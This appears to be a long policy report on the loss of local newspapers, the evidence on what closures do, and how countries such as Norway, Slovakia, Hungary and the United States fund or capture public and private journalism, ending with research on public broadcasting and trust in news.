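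The two percentages are less different than they look. Most facilities had no violation in most years, so Heese and colleagues added one to every figure before converting it to a logarithm, which distorts the percentages. An extra 1.6 violations a year per 100 facilities, on top of an average of 16, would produce roughly the result they found. If each extra violation brought the median fine of about $15,000, that would account for the whole rise in penalties without offences becoming more serious. The researchers could count only violations that regulators caught. If reporters used to alert regulators, some offences went unnoticed after the closures and the true increase was larger.

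In *No News is Bad News*, Matherly and Greenwood (2023) asked whether newspaper closures embolden corrupt officials. They studied 65 major American dailies that closed between 1996 and 2018. Greenwood chose major dailies because they could afford serious investigations, according to an article in the *Columbia Journalism Review*. The researchers compared federal corruption charges, such as bribery, in court districts that lost one of these papers with charges in districts that did not, and found that charges rose after closures. Charges are an imperfect measure of corruption because they also depend on how hard prosecutors pursue it. But there is no obvious reason for prosecutors to try harder just after a newspaper closes, and they would have fewer published stories to start from.

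The evidence on voters links the loss of local newspapers to political division. *Written Testimony of Steven Waldman, President of Rebuild Local News* (2026) cites a 2018 study by Joshua Darr, Matthew Hitt and Johanna Dunaway in which voters who lost a local newspaper became more likely to vote along party lines. Split-ticket voting, or choosing candidates from different parties for different offices in the same election, requires voters to judge candidates separately, which is easier with some local information.

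In *Home Style Opinion* (2021), the same three political scientists later studied a Californian newspaper that dropped national politics from its opinion page and filled the space with local writers and subjects. Politically engaged readers then felt less distant from members of the other party than similar people in a comparable community whose newspaper had not changed. The study covered only one newspaper, and the result applies to people who already followed politics, but it suggests that what a paper covers matters as well as whether it exists.

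Waldman also tells senators that 70% of American voters could name their mayor in 1966 and only 40% in 2016. Newspapers declined over that period, but so much else changed that the drop is weak evidence of the effect of closures.

These closure studies measured interest rates, penalties, criminal charges and votes, but not whether people believed more false claims after their newspaper shut. Those outcomes matter in themselves, and they give good reason to think that reporters restrain the powerful. They are only indirect evidence on misinformation, because a town could borrow cheaply while its residents still believed a false story about a vaccine.

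### Offering people free subscriptions

In *Unsubscribed and undemanding*, Hopkins and Gorton (2024) tested whether giving people more local news helps, with 5,059 Pennsylvania residents as participants. They registered their plan in advance so they could not pick out favourable results afterwards. They randomly chose who would get various kinds of encouragement to read the state's leading newspapers. They offered 2,529 people free online subscriptions.

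CJR's *They Gave Local News Away for Free. Virtually Nobody Wanted It* (2024) reports that only 44 people, or 1.7% of the group, accepted an offer of free news from the *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette* or *The Philadelphia Inquirer*. Everyone in the group had answered political surveys before, so they were probably more interested in politics than the average resident. The offer had minimal effects on the group as a whole.

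So few people subscribed that the experiment could hardly have detected an effect. Suppose that subscribing raised the share of people who could name their mayor by 20 percentage points, a huge effect. If 1.7% of a group subscribed, the share in the whole group would rise by about 0.35 points, but chance alone typically produces a difference of about 1.4 points between two groups of 2,500 people. The experiment therefore gives strong evidence that people don't want free subscriptions, but very little about how the paper affects those who read it.

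A smaller experiment tested the effects of reading more directly. Andrew Trexler, then at Duke University, offered about 500 registered voters in North Carolina two free months of the Raleigh *News & Observer*, and 3.8% activated the subscription, according to PsyPost's *Free newspaper subscriptions were offered to thousands. The results were stunningly bleak*. The newspaper also emailed dozens of newsletters to people in the trial, whether or not they had subscribed. Recipients opened more than half of these emails, but about a quarter opted out of them. Trexler found no effect across a wide range of civic and political outcomes. A few months of headlines may be too little to change people's politics, but the result is discouraging for anyone who hopes that sending people local news will make them better informed.

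Closures could do harm even though free subscriptions do so little good, because a closure ends the reporting, while a subscription only changes who can read it. Both newspapers in the Pennsylvania experiment kept reporting throughout, so officials had the same reasons to behave well, and everyone in the study benefited whether or not they had a subscription. Officials can also fear exposure even when a newspaper has few readers, because a story can matter if a prosecutor, a bond investor or a rival candidate reads it, or if a television station repeats it.

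The two kinds of study also involve different people. A closure takes the paper away from its most committed readers. When Hopkins and Gorton offered *The Philadelphia Inquirer* for free, its most committed readers had probably already subscribed.

*What Do News Readers Want* (2026) suggests that committed readers are willing to pay for local reporting. It uses records of every visit and digital subscription at one big-city American newspaper from 2020 to 2024. Readers hit the paywall at more or less random moments, so economists could see which kinds of article people would pay to continue reading. These people had already chosen to visit the site, though, which most of Hopkins and Gorton's sample would not do even for free.

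The evidence therefore favours paying for reporters over paying for residents' subscriptions. But it also means that a government can rescue a newsroom whose work still doesn't reach most of the public directly. AI assistants might help that work reach more people, since someone who would never subscribe may still ask ChatGPT about a road closure. Waldman quotes OpenAI's estimate of about a million prompts a week seeking local news, which is a small number for a product with 800 million weekly users worldwide.

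### News deserts in 2026

Researchers at Northwestern University's Medill journalism school count 238 American counties with no locally based source of professional news, almost 8% of the country's roughly 3,100 counties. The number rose by 26 in a year, the largest annual rise in at least five years. Between July 2025 and August 2026, 170 newspapers closed, 30 of them in Illinois. In the south of that state, closures left a 130-mile stretch across five counties with almost no local journalism. The nearest regional paper has three news reporters for an area as large as Massachusetts and New Jersey combined.

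The Local News Initiative, which publishes the count, blames the closures on shrinking print advertising income and a rise of nearly 18% in the price of newsprint. About 5,400 newspapers remain, 40% fewer than in 2004. New outlets, most of them digital, are opening more slowly than old ones close. The Initiative's *Inside the 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026) identified 287 start-ups between 2022 and 2026. Rural areas, where news deserts are concentrated, have gained least from them, as Kennedy's *Digital startups are a bright spot* (2025) noted about the previous year's count.

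A count of counties with no outlet misses places where a newspaper survives with hardly any staff. Rebuild Local News, the advocacy group Waldman leads, counts journalists instead. It estimates that the United States had about 40 per 100,000 people in 2002 and has 8.2 now. Its *New Local Journalist Index Reveals 2026 Data on Local News Crisis* (2026) classifies 70% of counties as severely short of coverage, nine times the share that Medill's researchers count as news deserts. The group campaigns for public support for local news, so it has an interest in a broad definition, but Medill's definition would treat a county with one overworked reporter as served.

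The AI industry is producing local stories that need reporters. *AI Data Centers Are Being Built Where Local Journalists Aren’t* (Baker, 2026), an analysis for the same group, finds that half of the data-centre projects are going to communities with too few reporters to scrutinise their costs and benefits. Residents there will have to rely heavily on the developer and the council for information about water use, electricity prices and tax breaks.

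The decline is slower in some countries outside the United States. Germans trust their news more than Americans do and still have a strong local press, but the number of local newsrooms there is also falling, according to *They Think AI Can Do More Than It Actually Can* (Cifliku and Heuer, 2026). Most research on closures is American, but a German or Norwegian town that loses its paper may still have a regional public broadcaster.

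### What replaces a local paper

Waldman argues that national outlets and social media tend to fill the gap. A neighbourhood Facebook group can be fast and useful, particularly for news of lost dogs and blocked roads, and its members can correct each other. But nobody in it has a duty to attend the budget meeting or check a rumour before it spreads. Private groups also leave little that a search engine or an AI assistant can retrieve later.

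Some local newspapers are replaced by what Americans call "pink slime" sites, which have the name and layout of a town paper but exist to promote a party or cause without saying so. *Countering the Mosaic of Threats to Press Functions* (2025), a chapter in a book on press law, says that short-staffed newsrooms at genuine newspapers increasingly print packaged stories from public relations firms and disguised partisan groups. Foreign governments also imitate local papers, and Waldman cites NewsGuard's finding that chatbots regularly pick up stories from fake local sites that Russia created.

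A news desert is a data void that such sites can fill, because an invented scandal about the mayor may be the only recent search result. Nobody has yet measured how much more often assistants repeat false local stories in places without a newspaper. This would be quite easy to test, since Medill publishes its data by county.

AI has made these imitations cheaper, and it is also changing the newspapers that survive. Suzgun and colleagues report that Jenna Russell and colleagues audited 1,500 American newspapers in 2025 and found that about 9% of newly published articles were partly or wholly AI-generated. Smaller local outlets published such articles disproportionately often, and newspapers rarely told their readers. An audit of that size has to rely on AI-detection software, which makes mistakes. AI-generated articles can also be accurate, as a summary of football results might be.

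The effect of AI-written articles depends on where their facts come from. Cifliku and Heuer interviewed 21 local journalists in western Germany, who used AI mainly to help with writing and rarely to process data, although they were willing to try it for finding stories. They thought automating repetitive tasks would leave them more time for research. But an editor with no reporters can also use AI to turn a council's press release into an article. The newspaper then publishes as much as before, but an AI assistant that retrieves the article will present the council's account as independent reporting.

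## How governments fund journalism without controlling it

Even a newspaper with plenty of reporters may print a council's press releases as news if the council pays their wages. A government that wants independent journalism therefore has to keep ministers from using funding to reward or punish coverage. The usual method is arm's-length funding, in which fixed rules or an independent body allocate the money. This is meant to prevent media capture, in which a government, party or owner uses money, appointments or law to control what a news organisation publishes.

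### Ways to pay

Most public money for media goes to broadcasters. *Public financing of news media in the EU* (Henningsen and Krčál, 2024) puts public funding of the EU's public service media at €22.2 billion in 2021, or about €50 per person. It estimates support for private news media at €1.32 billion in 2022, or about €3 per person, excluding reduced VAT and state advertising. The gap in spending on journalism is smaller than these totals suggest, because broadcasters also make drama, sport and children's programmes. Public broadcasters spent about €4.8 billion on news and current affairs in 2020. The figures for private media are rough, since many governments publish little about whom they pay.

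| Channel | Who pays | Who decides | Who qualifies | How a government could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence fee or household levy | Households | Government or parliament, sometimes on expert advice | The public broadcaster | Freeze the fee while prices rise |
| Earmarked tax | Taxpayers, according to income | Parliament | The public broadcaster | Lower the rate, or add duties without money |
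| Annual budget grant | All taxpayers | Government and parliament, every year | The public broadcaster | Cut it after unwelcome coverage |
| Production grants | All taxpayers | A regulator applying a formula | Outlets that meet published criteria | Rewrite the criteria to exclude a critic |
| VAT exemption | The treasury, in lost revenue | Parliament | Every publication that fits the definition | Threaten to end it for the whole press |
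| Tax credits | The treasury, in lost revenue | The tax authority, sometimes with a panel | Outlets that employ journalists | Narrow the definition of a news outlet |
| Project funds | All taxpayers | A panel that judges applications | Projects that match the fund's aims | Write political aims into the criteria |
| Shared reporters | A public broadcaster or the state | The funder and the employing newsroom | Titles that join the scheme | Keep reporters away from sensitive subjects |

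Licence fees supply about 57% of the money for public broadcasters in the EU, but many countries have dropped them. By 2023, 11 member states relied mainly on a fee and 14 on the state or regional budget, while Finland and Sweden had an earmarked tax. Budget funding is cheaper to collect, and people can't avoid paying by concealing that they own a television, but ministers can reopen the amount every year. Henningsen and Krčál see the earmarked tax as a compromise that combines the advantages of both. Finland also pays its tax into a fund outside the state budget, which makes the money harder to divert, although the government can still put financial pressure on the broadcaster in other ways.

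Germany has gone furthest in taking decisions about funding public broadcasters away from politicians. *Public service media*, Born and Lewis's paper in a British Academy collection on the future of the BBC, describes the process. The broadcasters estimate what they need for the next four years. A panel of independent experts checks the estimates and recommends a household levy, currently worth about £190 a year. The premiers of the 16 states then set it. They do not always follow the panel, so the system also depends on judges. Saxony-Anhalt blocked an increase in 2020 until the Constitutional Court imposed it the next year, and the premiers did not adopt the rise that the panel recommended for 2025.

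In Britain, central government sets the licence fee and makes key appointments to the BBC's board. It has reduced the BBC's income without interfering in its programmes. After inflation, the fee raised £1.3 billion less in 2023/24 than in 2012/13, partly because ministers froze it and partly because fewer people bought licences.

Private publishers get most of their help through rules that apply to every publisher in a category. VAT relief grows with sales, so it helps the largest titles most and does little for a small paper that is failing. Canada instead refunds 35% of newsroom wages, up to C$29,750 per employee a year. A publisher gets that money only by employing journalists, and no minister can raise one newspaper's share. Someone must still decide who counts as a news organisation. In Canada the tax authority does this, with advice from an outside panel.

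Project funds leave more room for suspicion. New Zealand spent NZ$55 million on public interest journalism from 2021 and asked applicants to show commitment to the principles of the Treaty of Waitangi, the country's founding agreement between the Crown and Māori chiefs. Ministers did not choose the stories, but opponents could describe the fund as a bribe for supporting government policy. Any condition on a contested subject invites that charge, even when newsrooms would have covered the subject the same way without the condition.

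The BBC's Local Democracy Reporting Service comes closest to directly funding the reporting that is lost when a local newspaper closes. The BBC pays for about 165 reporters. Local publishers employ them to cover councils, and hundreds of titles share their articles. This puts reporters in meetings that no single title could afford to cover. But if all those titles run the same article, a search engine or AI assistant may treat twenty pages based on one reporter's notes as twenty separate sources.

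### Norway's grants

Norway uses several of these channels at once. Kultur- og likestillingsdepartementet's *Tildelingsbrev til Medietilsynet* (2026), the culture ministry's funding letter to the Norwegian media authority, sets these amounts for the four direct grant schemes in 2026:

- Production grants, NOK 456.3 million, for news outlets in small markets and for alternatives to the leading paper.
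- Grants for Sámi newspapers, NOK 46.0 million.
- Grants for local audio and visual media, NOK 24.7 million.
- Innovation and development grants, NOK 24.5 million, aimed particularly at small local outlets.

Norway's direct grants total about NOK 552 million, a fourteenth of the NOK 7.76 billion that the public broadcaster NRK receives. That is less than NOK 100 per resident, compared with roughly NOK 1,400 for NRK. The media authority, Medietilsynet, applies the regulations and pays out the money, and the ministry does not choose the recipients.

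Norway's production grants appear to follow a formula. *Disse får pressestøtte* (Silvola, 2026) lists the grants for 159 newspapers, and at least ten local papers receive exactly NOK 1,093,077. The left-wing daily *Klassekampen* gets the maximum of NOK 45 million, the Christian daily *Dagen* gets NOK 19.9 million, and Document.no, a right-wing site that campaigns against immigration, gets NOK 3.2 million. A Labour government trying to buy friendly coverage would not distribute money this way.

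Medietilsynet turned down ten of the 13 new applicants. Most of the reasons were easy to check. Two applicants had too few subscribers, one published too few stories of its own, and one belonged to a company that earned more than a third of its turnover from other business. Three others, including the technology news site Shifter, did not meet the content requirements. Such requirements are the weak point of any formula, because a state body has to judge what counts as news.

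A formula can also be harsh. *Morgenbladet*, a weekly, gained NOK 4 million because its reader income had grown. *Dagsavisen* lost NOK 2.2 million, partly because its reader income had fallen and partly because a transitional rule had expired. Tying grants to reader income rewards papers that people want, but it cuts a paper's grant when its other income is also falling. The local paper *Askøy24* lost 46% of its grant in one year. A newsroom with two reporters can hardly plan for a cut that size, even if no politician had any part in it.

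To make funding more predictable, the Media Support Act requires the government to propose fixed economic frameworks for NRK and the direct grants every four years, which Parliament then approves, as the publishers' association MBL (2026) notes in its submission on the next period. *Fireårige styringssignaler* (Silvola, 2026) summarises the terms the government proposed in October 2026 for 2027–2030, which prioritise editorial development in local media and getting more young people to use editorial media. These terms remain proposals until Parliament votes on them. It dealt with the previous year's culture budget on 15 December.

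The government wants to add NOK 30 million to production grants and NOK 10 million to innovation grants in 2027, according to Jallow (2026), in *Føreslår 40 millionar meir til mediestøtte*. NRK would get NOK 251 million more, a 3.2% increase that Greger (2026), in *Over 8 milliarder til NRK*, describes as an adjustment for rising prices. In *Innspill til fireårige styringssignaler i perioden 2027–2030* (2026), the journalists' union, Norsk Journalistlag, had asked for a much larger increase of at least NOK 150 million for the direct schemes. It also wanted the four-year amounts to be a minimum that later budgets could exceed.

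Greger (2026) reports in *Glade for at lokalavisene blir prioritert* that, as local newspapers had also hoped, the government will not require an outlet to have three full-time editorial posts to qualify for production grants. That rule would have hurt the smallest newsrooms. The newspapers did not get a VAT exemption for audio and video. The present exemption covers newspapers that consist mainly of text and still images, so it gives publishers a tax incentive to keep making the formats that young people use least.

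The four-year frameworks do not protect newspapers from other government decisions, such as cuts to delivery. From summer 2027 the government plans to deliver printed papers on only three weekdays in areas without commercial delivery, where about 20% of the population lives. In *Klassekampen advarer mot kutt i avisombæring* (Aarli-Grøndalen, 2026), *Klassekampen*'s editor, Mari Skurdal, warns that losing Saturday delivery could cost the paper tens of millions of kroner in subscriptions. If Skurdal is right, one newspaper could lose about as much as the government is adding for all 159. Skurdal has an obvious interest in a high estimate, and nobody has suggested that the government is trying to punish the paper. But a hostile government could cut delivery in the same way while claiming to have raised press support.

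### Editors, owners and the TV2 contract

Money is only one way to influence coverage. Under Norway's Media Liability Act, any outlet that regularly produces journalism must appoint an editor, and neither the owner nor the management may instruct or overrule that editor on editorial matters. The editor therefore has legal grounds to refuse an owner who wants a story dropped, and bears criminal and civil responsibility for what the outlet publishes. Owners still choose the editor and control the budget.

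Norway also pays a commercial broadcaster, TV2, up to NOK 150 million a year to provide news. The contract runs from 2024 to 2028 and requires TV2 to keep its main newsroom at least 100 kilometres from Oslo, have journalists in six other places, and broadcast at least 20 minutes of news every evening. Medietilsynet's *Allmennkringkastingsrapporten 2025* (2026) explains how the regulator checks this. TV2 submits accounts and an auditor's report every year. If it breaks a condition, Medietilsynet can fine it, and must deduct the cost of whatever TV2 failed to deliver.

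A contract like this gives ministers little to bargain with, because it specifies minutes, posts and locations and leaves the stories to TV2. In 2025 TV2 won Norway's main prize for investigative journalism for revealing that powerful Russians had bought property near Norwegian military sites. It is less clear how much extra news the state gets, because TV2 spent NOK 338 million on the news broadcasts against a required minimum of NOK 250 million and might have produced much of this news anyway. There was also no competitor to drive down the price, since TV2 was the only applicant, according to the award decision, Kultur- og likestillingsdepartementet's *Vedtak om tildeling av avtale om kommersiell allmennkringkasting til TV 2 AS*.

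### How a government captures a broadcaster

Slovakia's government used first money and then the law against RTVS, the public radio and television broadcaster. In 2023 the country replaced its licence fee with a budget contribution to RTVS of 0.17% of GDP. The coalition that Robert Fico formed that autumn cut the contribution to 0.12%, a reduction of almost a third. Henningsen and Krčál suggest that a fixed share of GDP can protect a broadcaster from political bargaining, but parliament can still change the share by law.

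In June 2024 parliament went further and abolished RTVS, ending its director-general's term about three years early. A new body, STVR, took over its channels and staff on 1 July. Parliament chooses five members of STVR's nine-member council and ministers choose the other four. The council picks the director-general, so a government with a majority can decide who runs the broadcaster. The culture minister, Martina Šimkovičová, argued that RTVS was biased. She may have been partly right, but that does not explain why politicians should choose the whole council. People still disagree about how the change has affected daily coverage, which is hard to measure.

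Parties of the left and right have installed their own people at Italy's public broadcaster, RAI, for decades, and the current rules let each new majority do so without a new law. Under these rules, which date from 2015, parliament elects four of RAI's seven directors, the cabinet appoints two and the employees elect one. The economy ministry, which owns almost all the shares, proposes the chief executive. In 2023 the chief executive, Carlo Fuortes, resigned, citing political conflict over the post after Giorgia Meloni's coalition took office. In April 2024 RAI cancelled an anti-fascist monologue by the novelist Antonio Scurati shortly before broadcast. Management denied censorship, and the dispute was partly about Scurati's fee. RAI journalists went on strike the next month over what they called political control.

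RAI is a weaker case than STVR. The presenter, Serena Bortone, read Scurati's text on air anyway, and newspapers printed it. As a result, many more Italians heard of it than would have watched the programme. But when a producer decides not to commission a monologue for fear of trouble, the public rarely finds out.

In Serbia, the dispute over the public broadcaster, RTS, centres on the council of the electronic media regulator, REM. Parliament elects the council, the council appoints the RTS board, and the board appoints the director-general, so a ruling party that controls parliament can influence every appointment. After a station canopy in Novi Sad collapsed in November 2024 and killed 16 people, students led months of protests and accused RTS of playing them down. In April 2025 they blockaded its buildings for about two weeks, demanding a properly chosen REM council because the old council's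 term had expired. President Aleksandar Vučić's supporters have accused RTS of helping the protesters, but criticism from both sides does not make it neutral, since one of them controls the appointments.

In Hungary, the governing party, Fidesz, used its two-thirds majority in parliament after 2010 to elect every member of the council that oversees the media. In 2018 owners friendly to the government gave more than 400 outlets to a single foundation. Advertising by ministries and state companies sustained this system. The economists Adam Szeidl and Ferenc Szucs (2021) found that Hungarian state companies placed more advertisements with outlets whose owners had political connections, and that these outlets reported less on government corruption. An earlier study by Rafael Di Tella and Ignacio Franceschelli found that Argentine newspapers gave less front-page space to corruption scandals in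 months when the government bought more advertising from them. State advertising is the most dangerous funding channel because governments usually allocate it without a formula.

Undoing capture is also difficult. Péter Magyar's Tisza party won Hungary's election in April 2026 after promising to suspend the public broadcaster's news until it could report impartially. A new government that removes propagandists quickly has to use the powers it condemned. Poland's new government faced this problem in December 2023, when Donald Tusk's ministers dismissed the heads of the public media and took a news channel off the air. After the president vetoed funding for the public media companies, the government put them into liquidation. Human rights lawyers who had criticised the old management doubted that the government's actions were legal. Waiting for a new law would have left the old management in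 charge, perhaps for years, because the president could have vetoed that law too.

### Withdrawal in the United States

Governments can also damage journalism by suddenly withdrawing funding. The Corporation for Public Broadcasting (CPB), a private non-profit body that Congress created in 1967, passed federal money to public radio and television, with more than 70% going to around 1,500 local stations. On paper this was a strong arm's-length system. Congress approved the money two years ahead so that unfavourable coverage could not affect the current budget, and the law barred federal officials from controlling programmes.

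It failed because Congress could take back what it had already approved. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the CPB to stop funding the national networks NPR and PBS, calling them biased. In July Congress cancelled the $1.1 billion set aside for the next two years. New spending usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, but cancelling approved spending at the president's request needs only a simple majority. The measure passed with 51 votes. The CPB dismissed most of its staff by the end of September. In January 2026 its board voted to dissolve it, arguing that an organisation without money would be open to political misuse.

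Politicians complained mainly about the national networks, but local stations lost the most. NPR got about 1% of its income directly from the federal government. Stations in cities could turn to rich donors, while some rural and tribal stations had relied on the CPB for more than half of their income. KYUK, which broadcasts in English and Yup'ik to villages in western Alaska, lost roughly 70% of its revenue. Weeks later, the remains of Typhoon Halong flooded the villages it serves. Penn State University transferred its station, WPSU, to a Philadelphia broadcaster. Arkansas's public television network voted to leave PBS because it could no longer afford the dues.

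Donors replaced only about a tenth of the lost federal funding, which weakens the objection that public funding merely displaces private gifts. If federal funding had been displacing donations one for one, donors would have filled the gap. Some of their gifts were a response to an emergency and may not last.

Political capture changes what a newsroom reports but leaves it open, while withdrawing its funding can close it. Capture may be worse for someone asking an AI assistant about a flood, since the assistant will find an official account under a trusted name. But a captured broadcaster can recover under better management, which is easier than restarting a station that has sold its transmitter and lost its reporters.

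### The European Media Freedom Act

The EU has tried to turn some of these lessons into law. Most of the European Media Freedom Act took effect on 8 August 2025 and applies directly in every member state. Its main rules on money and appointments are:

- Governments must respect the editorial independence of public service media.
- The heads and board members of public broadcasters must get their posts through open procedures with criteria set in advance, and serve terms long enough to be independent. A government may remove them early only in exceptional cases, with reasons that a court can review.
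- Public broadcasters must have adequate, sustainable and predictable funding under criteria set in advance.
- Public authorities must distribute state advertising by published, non-discriminatory criteria and report every year on who received it.

The act also protects journalists' sources and requires large platforms to give editorial media 24 hours' notice before removing or restricting their content for breaking the platform's terms. This notice does not help when a feed only ranks an article low.

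The rules on appointments address what happened at RTVS, but the Slovak parliament passed its law more than a year before they applied. It is also unclear how the rules would apply when a government abolishes an institution and creates another, which removes the director without a formal dismissal. The act does not define how much funding is adequate. Governments of regions and cities with fewer than 100,000 inhabitants can be exempt from parts of the advertising rules, although a town hall may be a local paper's largest advertiser.

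Enforcement is slow. The European Board for Media Services, which brings together national regulators, can only issue opinions. The Commission can take a government to court, and in December 2025 it opened proceedings against Hungary. Such cases often take years, longer than a government needs to replace a newsroom's management. National judges can apply the act sooner, which helps most in countries where the courts are still independent.

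The act does not bind Britain or Serbia, which is only a candidate for EU membership. It did not bind Norway either as of February 2026. That month, the Ministry of Culture and Equality told the Norwegian Media Authority to prepare for the act in case Norway decided to bring it into the EEA Agreement, which extends much of EU law to Norway. Norwegian newsrooms therefore rely mainly on national rules that a parliamentary majority could repeal.

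### Does public money crowd out commercial news?

Publishers object that a rich public broadcaster takes their customers, since fewer people may pay a newspaper for news that NRK gives away online. MBL (2025) argues that NRK's online content competes directly with private newsrooms and that NRK has grown more dominant while those newsrooms have had to restructure. Amedia (2025), a large owner of Norwegian local papers, adds that NRK competes for people's time and for journalists, and objects that the official inquiry covered only digital news. Both have a commercial interest in a smaller NRK, but the mechanism they describe is plausible.

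Annika Sehl, Richard Fletcher and Robert Picard compared EU countries in 2020 and found little or no evidence that stronger public broadcasters were associated with weaker commercial television or less payment for online news. Born and Lewis cite research on broadcasters in which higher public revenue per person was associated with higher commercial revenue per person, even after allowing for differences in GDP. Norway fits the pattern, with a generously funded broadcaster and many paying readers.

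These comparisons rule out a very large effect but could easily miss a moderate one. People in some countries are more interested in news, so they support a large public broadcaster and also buy subscriptions. Norwegian publishers might have had more subscribers if NRK had not offered free articles. Surveys of individuals have a similar problem, because people who read NRK and pay for nothing may have stopped paying because of NRK, or may use NRK because they never intended to pay.

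Medietilsynet commissioned two studies for the 2027–2030 decision. The consultancy Oslo Economics studied how NRK's digital news affects private outlets, and researchers at the University of Bergen studied NRK use and willingness to pay. Medietilsynet's own report, *NRKs bidrag til mediemangfoldet* (2026), covers both competition and NRK's contribution to media diversity. A summary by Norsk Journalistlag (2026) lists falling profitability across the industry among the main trends, but also says that media diversity is still strong and that NRK contributes a great deal to it. Profits can fall for reasons unrelated to NRK, such as lost advertising.

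Evidence from American radio suggests that whether public media crowd out commercial media depends on the market. Steven Berry and Joel Waldfogel (1999) found that public stations displaced commercial ones in large cities, where a commercial station could have survived, and that the effect was clearest in classical music. In small markets there was usually no commercial station to displace. Music on 1990s radio differs from news on the web, but the same logic applies. Another free national politics service in Oslo may take readers from newspapers that already cover parliament, while a reporter in a municipality without a newspaper has no local paper to displace.

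The hardest cases lie between these two, in towns where one paper survives on a few thousand subscribers. A free public website covering the same council could put that paper out of business, leaving the town with the same number of newsrooms and less competition. Norway partly avoids this by funding Samarbeidsdesken, which supplies local papers with research and data for their own investigations. It is a joint project of NRK, the local newspapers' association and a centre for investigative journalism, and the government plans to keep funding it in 2027.

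## Whether public funding raises trust and resistance to false claims

Norway spends fourteen times as much on its public broadcaster, NRK, as on direct grants to other news outlets. Most research on how public media funding affects audiences also concerns broadcasters, so it offers little evidence on whether grants to newspapers change what readers know or believe.

Supporters of public funding often argue that it makes people better informed or more resilient. This can mean that people trust the news more, know more about public affairs, believe fewer false claims, or live in a healthier democracy. A policy can achieve one of these without the others. For example, people may trust a broadcaster that misleads them, or be able to name every minister and still believe a false story about a vaccine.

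| Outcome | What researchers measured | Evidence that public funding improves it |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in news | Agreement that most news deserves trust most of the time | Suggestive. Users of public broadcasters trust news more, but countries with widely used broadcasters do not |
| Political knowledge | Quiz questions about current affairs | Well supported for regular viewers of independent broadcasters, though the size of the effect is uncertain |
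| Belief in false claims | Exposure to false stories, awareness of them and willingness to share them | Untested, because none of these measures is belief |
| Health of democracy | Expert ratings of countries | Suggestive. Countries that spend more score higher, but they are also richer |

### What people think of public service news

The broadest evidence of public opinion comes from the Reuters Institute's *Do people think public service news is good for their country?* (2026), part of the same yearly survey that found trust in news at its lowest since 2015. Respondents in 26 countries, 21 of them European, said whether news from public service broadcasters had a positive or negative effect on life in their country. On average, 37% called it positive, 22% negative, and 35% neither.

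Each country's net score is its positive share minus its negative share. Norway had the highest, at +48 (58% positive and 10% negative), and Serbia the lowest, at −23 (22% and 45%). The score was clearly positive in 18 countries, close to zero in Britain, Poland and the Czech Republic, and negative in Italy, Croatia, France, Slovakia and Serbia. Three of those last five have had recent fights over political control of the broadcaster.

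Critics' main complaint was also about control. Of the people who thought public service news had a negative effect, 71% objected to influence by political or other interests, and 47% thought it failed to provide trustworthy news. Few minded its effect on commercial competitors, which is the publishers' main objection. Respondents picked these complaints from a list, so the 71% may include people who would not have raised the subject themselves. Even among supporters, a majority agreed that public service news was free of commercial or political influence in only three of the 26 countries (Sweden, Australia and the United States).

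Opinions also depend on politics. In Finland the net score was +63 on the left and +18 on the right, and in Britain it was +18 and −36. Australia's was +65 and +3, according to the Reuters Institute's *The social impact of public service news* (2026). The United States had the widest gap. Italy, where a right-wing coalition has governed since 2022, was the only country where the left (−20) was much more negative than the right. This suggests people judge a broadcaster partly by who they think controls it. Slovaks across the political spectrum were negative on balance.

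A party's supporters don't always trust the public broadcaster more when their party is in power, though. *Examining trust in public service news providers* (Pickering and Sunahara, 2025) analysed 19 monthly surveys from December 2022 to June 2024, with about 11,000 respondents in England and 29,000 in Japan. Conservative voters trusted the BBC much less than other voters did, although the Conservatives were in government the whole time. In Japan, supporters of the governing Liberal Democratic Party trusted the public broadcaster, NHK, more than other people did. That party has dominated Japan's parliament, which approves NHK's budget, for most of the past 70 years.

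The amount of money does not explain these differences well. *Funding Democracy* (Neff and Pickard, 2021) gives the incomes of public broadcasters around 2018, adjusted for prices. Sweden's had $88 per resident and France's $89, yet Swedes are now strongly positive about public service news and the French are negative. British public broadcasters had 13 times as much per resident as American ones, but Americans are positive on balance and Britons are evenly split. The opinions were recorded eight years after these incomes, and some budgets have changed since.

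### Why a strong correlation does not show a cause

Reuters Institute researchers compared each country's net score with the share of its people who trust most news and found a strong link, with an R² of 0.72. This means that a straight line fitted to the countries' trust levels and net scores accounts for 72% of the variation in net scores.

However, with two variables, R² is the same whichever one is the predictor. Trust in news and opinions of public service news each account for 72% of the variation in the other, so the figure does not show which influences which.

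A good public broadcaster could raise trust in all news, which researchers call the "rainmaker" effect. The causation could also run in reverse, because people who already trust journalists are likely to think well of public service journalists too. Or a third factor, such as low corruption, could produce both. In a country with little corruption, people have good reason to trust institutions, and parties may find it easier to agree on a broadcaster's budget and then leave it alone. Joshua Benton suggests a shared cause of this kind in Nieman Lab's *Do countries with better-funded public media also have healthier democracies?* (2022). He points to research showing that people who see their country as a single community are more willing to pay for generous welfare states, and thinks the same applies to broadcasters.

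The same problem arises with individuals. In Britain 39% of people who use BBC news think public service news is good for the country, compared with 14% of those who don't. In Norway the figures are 66% for NRK's users and 36% for everyone else. Using a broadcaster's news may win people over, but people who dislike a broadcaster also switch it off. Jim Egan, who led the 2026 survey, thinks that getting critics to use public service news more is probably the key to changing their minds. That will achieve little if most of them avoid it because they already dislike it.

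### Trust in news

Several studies have tried to separate these explanations by comparing people who are alike in other ways. Chan and Yi (2024), in *Examining How Public Service Media Shapes Citizens' News Media Attitudes*, used survey data collected in 22 countries in early 2022 and adjusted for age, education, interest in news, how often people followed it, and how strong their political views were. In 18 of the countries, people who had used a public broadcaster's news in the past week, or got more of their news from one, trusted news in general more than other people did. The gap ranged from 0.08 points on a five-point scale in Japan to 0.32 in Sweden. It was 0.28 in Norway and 0.22 in the United States, where few people use public broadcasters. They found no such link in Argentina, Taiwan or South Africa. In Colombia, people who relied more on public outlets trusted news less.

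Chan and Yi were mainly interested in news avoidance, since people who avoid the news cannot learn from it. About a third of respondents sometimes or often avoided the news, ranging from 15% in Japan to 46% in the United States. People who trusted the news avoided it less in every country, though the link was weak in two. Using public service news was directly associated with less avoidance in only six countries. Chan and Yi suspect that public broadcasters reduce avoidance indirectly, by raising trust. They did not formally test this, because they surveyed each person only once and so could not tell which came first.

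If public broadcasters raise their users' trust, average trust should be higher in countries where more people use them. *News Media Trust and News Consumption* (Kalogeropoulos, Suiter and colleagues, 2019) tested this with a survey of 60,579 people in 35 countries, where the share of people using the public broadcaster for news each week ranged from 10% in Brazil to 83% in Austria. After allowing for other differences, it found no significant link between this share and trust in news. Its estimate and margin of error imply that moving from Brazil's share to Austria's would change average trust by between −0.16 and +0.12 points out of five.

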